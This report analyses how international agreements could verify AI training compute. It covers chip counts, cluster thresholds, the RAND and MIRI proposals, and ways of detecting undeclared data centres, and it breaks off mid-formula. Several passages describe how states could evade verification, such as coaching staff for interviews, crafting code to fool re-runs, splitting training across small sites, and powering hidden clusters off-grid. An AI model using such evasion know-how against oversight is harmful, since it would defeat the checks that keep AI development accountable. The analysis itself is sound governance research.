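# Locating, counting and inspecting AI training clusters: the practical problems of compute verification

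## What a compute-based verification regime checks

"Compute" means computing power and the machines that supply it. Compute verification means checking AI hardware to find out whether developers are following a rule, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a requirement to run safety tests before releasing a powerful model. Rival states are unlikely to limit themselves if they cannot tell whether the other side is doing the same, so proposals for international limits usually include a verification scheme. Most of these schemes start by checking where the AI chips are, how many there are and what they are computing.

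Much of the vocabulary comes from arms control. A declaration is an operator's or a state's own statement of its sites, chips or training runs. An inspectorate is the national or international body that checks the declaration against other evidence.

### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. It is very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a modern AI model does. One arithmetic step is called an operation, or FLOP. Operators mount the chips in servers and house the servers in data centres, which are buildings with large supplies of electricity and cooling. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. Chips that are training a model together have to keep exchanging results, so chips scattered across thousands of offices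 would not work well as a cluster.

During training, the chips work through a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model for users is a separate job called inference. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of operations the chips perform.

Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in laws and proposals, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 can manage. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or each other, so suppose they average 40% of their top speed, a share known as utilisation.

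- Useful speed of one chip: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
- Work required: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- In days, at 86,400 seconds each: about 2.9 million chip-days.
- On 30,000 chips: about 96 days.

The same run would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, more than two and a half years on 3,000, and about 79 years on 100. This is why a regime aimed at the largest training runs can leave universities and small firms alone. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 of them draw up to about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling.

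### Why hardware is easier to check than software

Inspectors mostly cannot yet rely on examining the model itself, although that would be ideal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by scientists who advise the United Nations but do not speak for it, judges current methods of interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. Data and code pose a different problem, because anyone with access can copy them and carry them out of the building on a drive.

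Chips are better suited to the job, and the board gives five reasons. Frontier models need them, and the compute used for such models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a millionfold increase. Large clusters are physical and use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. A government can withhold chips, which it cannot do with algorithms. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and interconnections. Finally, the supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

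Hardware checks measure how much computing a cluster does far more reliably than they identify what it is computing. For example, a power meter can show that a cluster was busy all spring, but without a good deal of further analysis it cannot show whether the cluster was training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one. Most of the difficulty in designing a verification regime comes from this gap.

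### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into four parts. It covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so the 96-day run above falls well within its scope.

Suppose a cluster's operator declares that it trained a certain model, with certain code and data, on 30,000 chips. Inspectors first have to establish that the description is accurate, meaning that the declared code and data really did produce that model. They then have to establish that what the operator described complies with the rules. If the rules require testing whether the model can help someone build weapons, someone must run the test or confirm that the reported score is genuine.

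The third task is to show that the known cluster was not used for anything else. In a year, 30,000 chips supply almost 11 million chip-days, enough for nearly four runs of this size. If the operator declares only one run, the inspectorate still needs an account of about three quarters of the year.

The last task is to show that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work. An operator's documents cannot settle this, because they would omit any hidden sites. Without this check, the other three lose much of their value, since a state could open its declared sites to every kind of inspection and train the forbidden model somewhere else.

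Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses to cooperate, a regime could presume a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make the refusal itself a violation. They are also clear that a rule may be poor even when compliance with it has been verified. For example, an inspectorate could prove that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the model might still be dangerous.

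### Six layers, of which three are nearly ready

The RAND paper proposes six "layers" for carrying out these checks. Each layer is a set of mechanisms that could verify compliance by itself if states built it out in full.

1. **Security features in the chips.** Functions built into the AI chip control what software it runs and log traces of its activity for confidential analysis.
2. **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared work.
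3. **Analog sensors.** Instruments such as power meters help estimate how much computing a cluster did, while separate trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work to see whether it adds up.
4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Staff get a protected and narrowly drawn route for reporting violations.
5. **Interviews.** Inspectors question personnel and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
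6. **National intelligence.** States gather evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations.

Satellite images and open-source information appear in the paper only as supplements, because they are less robust.

The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, and the paper describes whistleblower programmes as ready to implement. The three technical layers are not ready. Some chips already have useful security features, but a determined state could probably get round all three layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. These include confirming that a manufactured chip matches its published design, showing from the traffic inside a cluster that it ran only the claimed job, and catching code and data written specifically to fool a partial re-run.

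The layers available now are the hardest to evaluate. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. These two layers may also be less separate than the paper's phrase "largely independent" suggests. A state that staffed a secret project with a few hundred carefully screened people and coached them for interviews would weaken both. Network taps and analog sensors also share a dependency, since both are likely to need small trusted clusters to analyse the data they collect. Drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. These answers are still some way from devices that have survived an attack by a hostile intelligence service, and the researchers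 call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing.

### How soon states could do it

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which AI agreements states could verify and when. The answers vary a great deal with the kind of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
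|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

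Limits on frontier training belong in the fifth row. Under one scheme that could turn the "no" into a "yes", states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They would also build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test sensitive material without revealing it to either side. The report concludes that, in general, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and that research and policy work now would lower the later cost and ease security worries. Weapons are the main exception, because they are mobile and secret and few armies would welcome inspectors.

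Harack and colleagues reached this view on pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will extract far more capability from the same compute. Either development would undermine the simple model of one training run on 30,000 chips in one building. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too.

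They expect states to learn less without each other's cooperation than the RAND paper does. Satellites and spies can reveal a country's broad activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but can't reliably reveal in detail what the chips compute. If this is right, national intelligence is mainly useful for finding hidden clusters, and is weak at checking how a known cluster is used.

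Agreement among the main documents adds only limited confidence in the "yes" after five years, because the documents share contributors. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford report. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Trager and Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the Oxford report, all took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN board's brief. Even so, the brief records a wide range of opinion on hardware-based verification between states. The most optimistic experts thought it would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Given that range, the Oxford timetable is best read as an informed engineering judgement about a system that nobody has yet built.

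The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more confident about simpler facts. It thinks verifiers could establish, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has, at least roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference.

### What exists in late 2026

Export controls are the most developed instrument. The United States requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip Chinese buyers could get. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules again and extend them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

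Controls of this kind restrict supply and leave some record of where chips went, but they are not mutual verification, because China has promised nothing under them and gains no view of American clusters. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while the country builds up its own chip industry. If that continues, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of Chinese compute, and the argument from a concentrated supply chain will be somewhat weaker.

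The UN board notes that the European Union, the United States and China have laws requiring companies to self-report, but says outside checks are still needed.

The technology is at the pilot stage. The newest AI chips offer confidential computing, a feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs and see only the result. The board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attacker. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports that early experiments suggest patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, and it argues for trials in working Australian data centres. The article also describes an institutional gap in Australia that probably exists elsewhere. One office verifies nuclear and chemical commitments, a newer institute studies AI safety without an explicit verification mandate, and nothing connects the two.

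No treaty inspectorate for AI exists. The nearest thing to an agreement between the two leading AI powers dates from September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These contacts are useful, but each government decides what to report through the incident channel.

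The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. Bessent called this very important, and it may be, but the Oxford report found that prospects for verification were poorest for military AI.

Verification has at least reached the agenda at the United Nations. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Two permanent members of the Council showed little enthusiasm for anything resembling a global regulator. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security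 Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for Xinhua's Chinese service. Either country could veto a Council resolution that set up an inspectorate. Neither statement rules out a bilateral arrangement, though, and the United States concluded its incident agreement with China in the same week.

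## Which clusters the rules cover

A regime must define which clusters it covers before anyone can declare or inspect them. A covered cluster is one large enough to fall under the rules. To define "large enough", drafters must decide which processors count as AI chips, when separate machines count as one cluster, what unit measures a cluster's size, and what threshold, in those units, brings it under the rules. The choice of unit and the definition of "one cluster" cause more practical trouble than the threshold, though people mostly argue about the threshold.

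*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) answers all four questions in treaty language. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction and wants states to halt its development. The paper's thresholds are very low for that reason, but anyone drafting a milder treaty would face the same problems.

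### Four ways to measure size

| Unit | Who can measure it | When | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Forecast before, running count during, total after | Better algorithms |
| Peak operations per second | The operator, or anyone who knows the type and number of chips | Before training | Faster chips |
| Number of chips | Anyone with access to the racks or delivery records | Before training | Faster chips |
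| Electrical power | The operator and the power company; outsiders roughly | Before training, from the equipment; during, from a meter | More efficient chips |

Total training operations come closest to what a regulator cares about, since more training has generally produced a more capable model. They are also the hardest quantity for an outsider to check. Before the run, an outsider has only the developer's forecast, and the final total isn't known until the model exists. Faster chips do not weaken a limit on total operations, but better algorithms do. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which reaching a given capability takes a third as many operations each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would in two years allow a model as capable as one that would take 9 × 10^26 operations to train today.

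Peak operations per second describe what a cluster could do, whatever its owner plans. The US Commerce Department used this unit in a reporting rule it proposed in 2024, with a line at 10^20 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second for each H100, that is 100,000 chips:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000

The threshold in chips depends on which speed one takes from the data sheet. A chip can work with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast but less precisely, with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the 100,000 above. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1.98 × 10^15, which lowers the threshold to about 50,000 chips. Nvidia's data sheets usually print a figure twice as high again, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data. An operator who used that figure would calculate a threshold of about 25,000 chips, so a rule that gives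 a speed but no number format leaves room for a fourfold disagreement. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organisation estimates the world's AI hardware, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers without skipping zeros.

A plain chip count doesn't depend on the data sheet, and inspectors can check it by walking along the racks. But the computing power of a chip keeps changing. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% in number and doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An unamended limit on the number of chips would have allowed about a fifth more computing power after three months.

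Power is the only one of the four that outsiders can estimate reasonably well without the operator's help. A power threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a computing capacity threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the record sites doubles about every 23 months, so a fixed power threshold still allows more computing capacity over time.

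A threshold set in megawatts covers different sites from one set in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. A 100-megawatt threshold would cover it, but a threshold of 100,000 H100s would not. The reverse happens with efficient chips. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s needs only about 84 megawatts. In a treaty between the United States and China, a power threshold would therefore be stricter for the side with less efficient chips.

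The rules need more than one unit of measurement. Scher and colleagues sensibly limit training runs by total operations and use peak speed to decide which clusters to inspect, because inspectors can establish peak speed before a run begins. Power is more useful as a clue to where large clusters are.

### Converting mixed chips to H100-equivalents

Most large owners have several kinds of chip, so a threshold based on peak speed needs a common unit. To count in H100-equivalents, the inspectorate divides the peak speed of each type of chip by that of an H100, multiplies by the number of chips of that type, and adds up the results for all types.

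Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site with 20,000 H100s and 10,000 TPUv7s therefore has 20,000 + (10,000 × 2.3) = 43,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit operations, and the MIRI draft compares them on 16-bit operations. Either choice usually gives about the same ratio, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed on nearly every chip, but everyone needs to use the same one.

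The conversion uses chips' rated speeds, so two clusters with the same rating can perform quite differently if one has less memory or slower connections between its chips. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with a second test based on memory. A cluster falls under the rules if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Seventeen chips that each have an H100's 80 gigabytes and a fifth of its speed total only 3.4 H100-equivalents, but their 1,360 gigabytes exceed the memory limit. Scher and colleagues included the memory test to hinder training spread across many small groups of chips.

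### Matching the cluster line to the training limit

A line for clusters and a limit on training runs have to fit together. If the cluster line is too high, a developer can break the training limit on a cluster that nobody inspects. The number of chips needed is:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, so each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second. This is about two and a half times the speed assumed in the earlier example of a 96-day run on 30,000 chips, which used 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. At the faster speed, a 90-day run of 10^24 operations needs about 130 H100s, a run of 10^25 needs 1,300 and a run of 10^26 needs 13,000.

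A regime that capped training at 10^26 operations but inspected only clusters above 100,000 H100s would therefore miss a cluster of 90,000, which could reach the cap in 13 days. The inspection threshold would have to be nearer 13,000 chips, and lower still if a developer might train for a year or two. The American threshold of 10^20 operations a second is reasonable for finding out who owns the biggest clusters, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a cap of 10^26 operations.

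### How many sites each line brings in

The number of clusters at the top of the range is fairly well documented. In September 2024, Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was the only site in Epoch AI's data that had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. About 25 sites had reached that threshold by the time Epoch AI published its table in June 2026, and its projections put the number at 34 by early December. If 10^20 refers to 8-bit operations, the threshold falls to 50,000 and the projected December figure rises to 42. The number of clusters covered will keep growing in this way unless someone raises the threshold.

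These figures are too low for the world as a whole. Epoch AI has since extended its coverage to 99 sites, which it estimates hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It defines a "data centre" as buildings near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, that share a hardware owner or an operator. This is not quite the same as a cluster, because the buildings may not be networked together.

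A rough world total lets us estimate the rest. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt and older sites have fewer, so 1,000 is a fair average. That gives about 16 million H100-equivalents at the 99 sites and, at 46% coverage, about 34 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported 15 million in January, so the world figure is plausible given how fast sales have grown.

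Nobody has published how the 34 million divide between large and small sites. Suppose that 65% are in sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that these sites average 350,000, like the 34 sites mentioned above. Another 20% are in sites averaging 30,000, 10% are in sites averaging 3,000, and 5% are in clusters averaging 100.

| Line, in H100-equivalents | Sites above it under these assumptions | Most there could be (34 million ÷ line) |
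|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 60 | 340 |
| 10,000 | about 290 | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | about 1,400 | 34,000 |
| 16 | about 18,000 | 2.1 million |

The number of sites in the bottom row is little better than a guess. If small clusters held 2% of the total instead of 5%, it would fall to about 8,000. Existing lists do not help much with small clusters. The database in *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, contains over 500 clusters but covered only 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. Even with the lower figure, moving the threshold from 100,000 to 16 multiplies the number of sites by more than a hundred, while the computing power covered rises by only about half. Most of the added computing power comes from lowering the threshold to 10,000. Lowering it from 1,000 to 16 adds most of the sites but no more than 5% of the world's capacity.

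The threshold also affects which kinds of owners the rules cover. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An inspectorate would deal mostly with a few companies that have large legal departments if the threshold were high, and with thousands of universities and smaller firms if it were low.

### The MIRI draft agreement

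Scher and colleagues set a low threshold. Their draft agreement describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could use at most 10^23 operations. These limits are below current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

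The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, or above the memory limit. The chips must also be in the same place, have connections between machines totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, or have been networked by their owners to work together. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers come to exactly 16, so they fall outside the definition. Adding a third in the same building would make all three a covered cluster. Newer chips exceed the limit in smaller numbers, and seven TPUv7s would be enough.

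The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. On the assumptions above, an uninspected cluster of that size could reach the monitored range, at 10^22 operations, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned range, at 10^24. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would not affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of detecting small clusters favours a higher threshold. They think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably are too, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. They expect a threshold of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and accept that it may still have to drop to 8.

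Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to give the coalition's technical body a register of its covered clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move.

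During the same 120 days, states would consolidate their covered clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. If a state still had too many locations to monitor, the technical body could require it to consolidate further.

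Declared facilities would then accept continuous on-site verification, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power and network traffic, and re-running of declared work. If these methods could not show that the chips were doing permitted work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at each commercial nuclear plant. The precedent is good for a gigawatt data centre but much weaker for a site with three servers, which is why the draft needs small clusters to be consolidated.

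The 120-day deadline is the least convincing part. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities after decades of work, while the MIRI threshold would cover about 18,000 sites before consolidation, on the estimate above. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which states would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and then smaller ones. They worry that this would give states more time to hide chips. That is a real drawback, but an inspectorate that began with about 60 sites could at least visit them.

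### Hard cases

**A cluster with several tenants.** Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the rules measured each tenant's share separately, a large site could disappear from them. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and three equal tenants would each have 93,000, just under a line of 100,000. The rules should therefore measure the hardware as a whole and put the duty to declare it on the operator. (Tenants from other countries raise further problems of jurisdiction.)

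The MIRI definition has the opposite fault, because it counts chips in one place as a cluster even if no cable joins them. If three unrelated firms each keep one eight-chip server in the same rented hall, the three servers form a covered cluster. That is probably right for a treaty meant to guard against someone connecting them later, but it means a firm can come under the rules because of what other tenants keep in the hall.

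A limit on training runs does not apply to a cluster used mainly for inference, while a limit based on capacity covers it in full. This affects a lot of hardware. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI doubts that the laboratories use even half of that. The rules should cover inference clusters, because many of them could switch to training, but should require lighter checks where the equipment allows it. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the MIRI draft would allow the technical body to restrict those connections. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model improves by practising on tasks, and much of the work is generating answers, which is inference done for the purpose of training.

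**Chips in storage.** A warehouse of crated chips uses almost no power and trains nothing, so it is covered by a threshold based on the number of chips, but not by one based on power use or by a limit on training runs. A definition that required chips to be "networked" or "in operation" would exclude the crated chips, and their owner could install them later. The MIRI draft requires only that the chips be in the same place, and it counts broken or surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Registers and sales records will not match if they treat storage differently. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they have been delivered, which can be well before they are running in a data centre.

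Developers already commonly spread one training run over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts Grok 3, which xAI trained in one place, with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across many, and calls the latter distributed training. Decentralised training has no central coordinator, and volunteers or separate organisations contribute their own chips. INTELLECT-1, a smaller model, had many contributors in many places.

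A limit on total operations covers all of these cases in principle, because it applies wherever the operations happen. A threshold for each site can miss training that is split across several sites. For example, ten sites with 1,300 H100s each can together perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, ignoring losses from the slower links between them, while each site stays far below a threshold of 10,000 H100s.

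### Why distributed training pushes the line down

If developers can divide a run among ten sites, a threshold that applies to single sites has to be about ten times lower to cover the same run. In the estimate above, lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents raises the number of sites from about 290 to 1,400. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five staff, allowing for shifts and leave. Continuous presence at every site would therefore take about 7,000 inspectors at the lower threshold, compared with 1,450 at the higher one. At the MIRI threshold, without consolidation, it would take about 90,000.

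It is uncertain how far this will go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews evidence that newer methods, which exchange much less data between sites, could make training possible over typical internet connections. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs. If they do, frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

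This would affect the MIRI definition early. Scher and colleagues set the 25-gigabit condition because that speed is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so it separates real clusters from scattered computers. Once training works well over slower links, the speed condition no longer does this. The definition then relies on the condition that the chips are networked to work together, which depends on how people use them. An inspector can look up the speed of a cable, but would need to know a good deal about the work the chips are doing to tell whether they meet that second condition.

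Drafters can avoid lowering the threshold as far if they count together all the chips that one owner or tenant controls, wherever they are. This would cover a run like GPT-4.5's without lowering the threshold for anyone else. Because a few companies own most of the hardware, the extra sites would mostly belong to operators already under inspection. The rule would not cover a decentralised run with many small contributors, but those runs are far from the frontier for now, and it seems wrong to inspect thousands of small sites just to cover them.

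Better algorithms push in the same direction and are harder to address in the wording of the rules. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, a threshold of 13,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 480 in three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training, including distributed methods that would work outside monitored facilities. They acknowledge that this is controversial and say they are not excited about it. Without such restrictions, their own threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below 2 within two years.

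## Finding data centres that nobody declared

A threshold does not help the inspectorate find a cluster it has never heard of. An undeclared site is a facility with a covered cluster that its operator or host state did not declare. To find one, outsiders look for traces of what a large cluster needs, such as electricity, cooling, a building, money and staff. How well this works depends mostly on the size of the cluster.

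### How size affects the search

The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling roughly double an H100's own 700 watts, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

- 100,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts
- 5,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 7 megawatts

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a similar figure of about 130 megawatts for the larger cluster. They estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so a 140-megawatt site could be confused with few others, while a 7-megawatt site looks like an ordinary data centre.

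| H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Few |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large chiller plants | Few of that size |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | Towers or chillers | Ordinary data centres |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 140 kW | Packaged air conditioners | Much of any town |

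*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, is the source for most of the descriptions of cooling equipment here. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual enough to attract attention. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

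Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The evidence is thin and comes from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

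The side with more efficient chips could hide more computing in a data centre that draws less than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts would power about 12,000 H100-equivalents with equipment like that at Colossus 2, but about 4,800 with Huawei equipment like that at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

### What each signal shows

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling units, generators, substations | Underground halls, most small sites | None |
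| Infrared images | Waste heat, and so whether a site is running | Heat pumped into a lake or the sea | None from orbit; airspace for aircraft and drones |
| Power data | Large loads that run day and night | Sites with their own generators, or inside a power plant | The power company's help, or espionage |
| Construction records | Address, floor plans, generator capacity | Projects whose permits are secret | Public in many places; otherwise the host state's help |
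| Supplier records | Orders for specialised cooling and electrical equipment | Suppliers that answer to the violator | The suppliers or their governments |
| Customs data | Surges in chip imports | Chips made at home, older chips | Trading states' records |
| Financial data | Large or unusual payments | Shell companies, secret state budgets | Banks and financial regulators |
| Open sources | Announcements, news reports, social media posts | Sites that nobody talks about | None |
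| Whistleblowers | What a site is for, and who runs it | Small, carefully screened teams | A safe way to reach staff |
| Intelligence | Plans, communications, hidden ownership | Projects with good security | None from the host state |

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Its researchers use free, low-resolution images to watch for cleared land and new roofs, and buy sharper ones to count fans.

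The New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch AI knew that some were in Madison County. Its researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it matched those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

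Most of Epoch AI's searches start with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. A state hiding a cluster would try to prevent such leads. Cooling equipment usually reveals a large site, but Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

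Power data have a different weakness, since other businesses also use a lot of electricity around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten point to smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. They also cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging 75 megawatts each. A violator could also stay off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large cluster covertly.

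Paper records are useful for finding undeclared data centres built by companies, but much less so for those built by governments. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often includes blueprints and the owner's name. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 140-megawatt site costs about $4.2 billion and a 7-megawatt site about $210 million. Banks could report payments that large, as they already report suspicious transactions. But a ministry that buys domestic chips from a state-owned firm for a secret site may leave no permit, customs entry or foreign payment.

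Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite a precedent for paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awards them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. As an indication of how many people could report a hidden AI project, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that the numbers could fall as AI takes over engineering work. This is a serious problem in late 2026, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, though a hidden site would still need electricians and guards.

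Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted messages and human sources. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these agencies too, and would have to judge evidence without always knowing its sources.

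### Estimating capacity from outside

Once researchers have found a site, they need to know whether it is large enough to fall under the rules. Epoch AI usually starts with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Its researchers took specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and its floor area. They then calculate:

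IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

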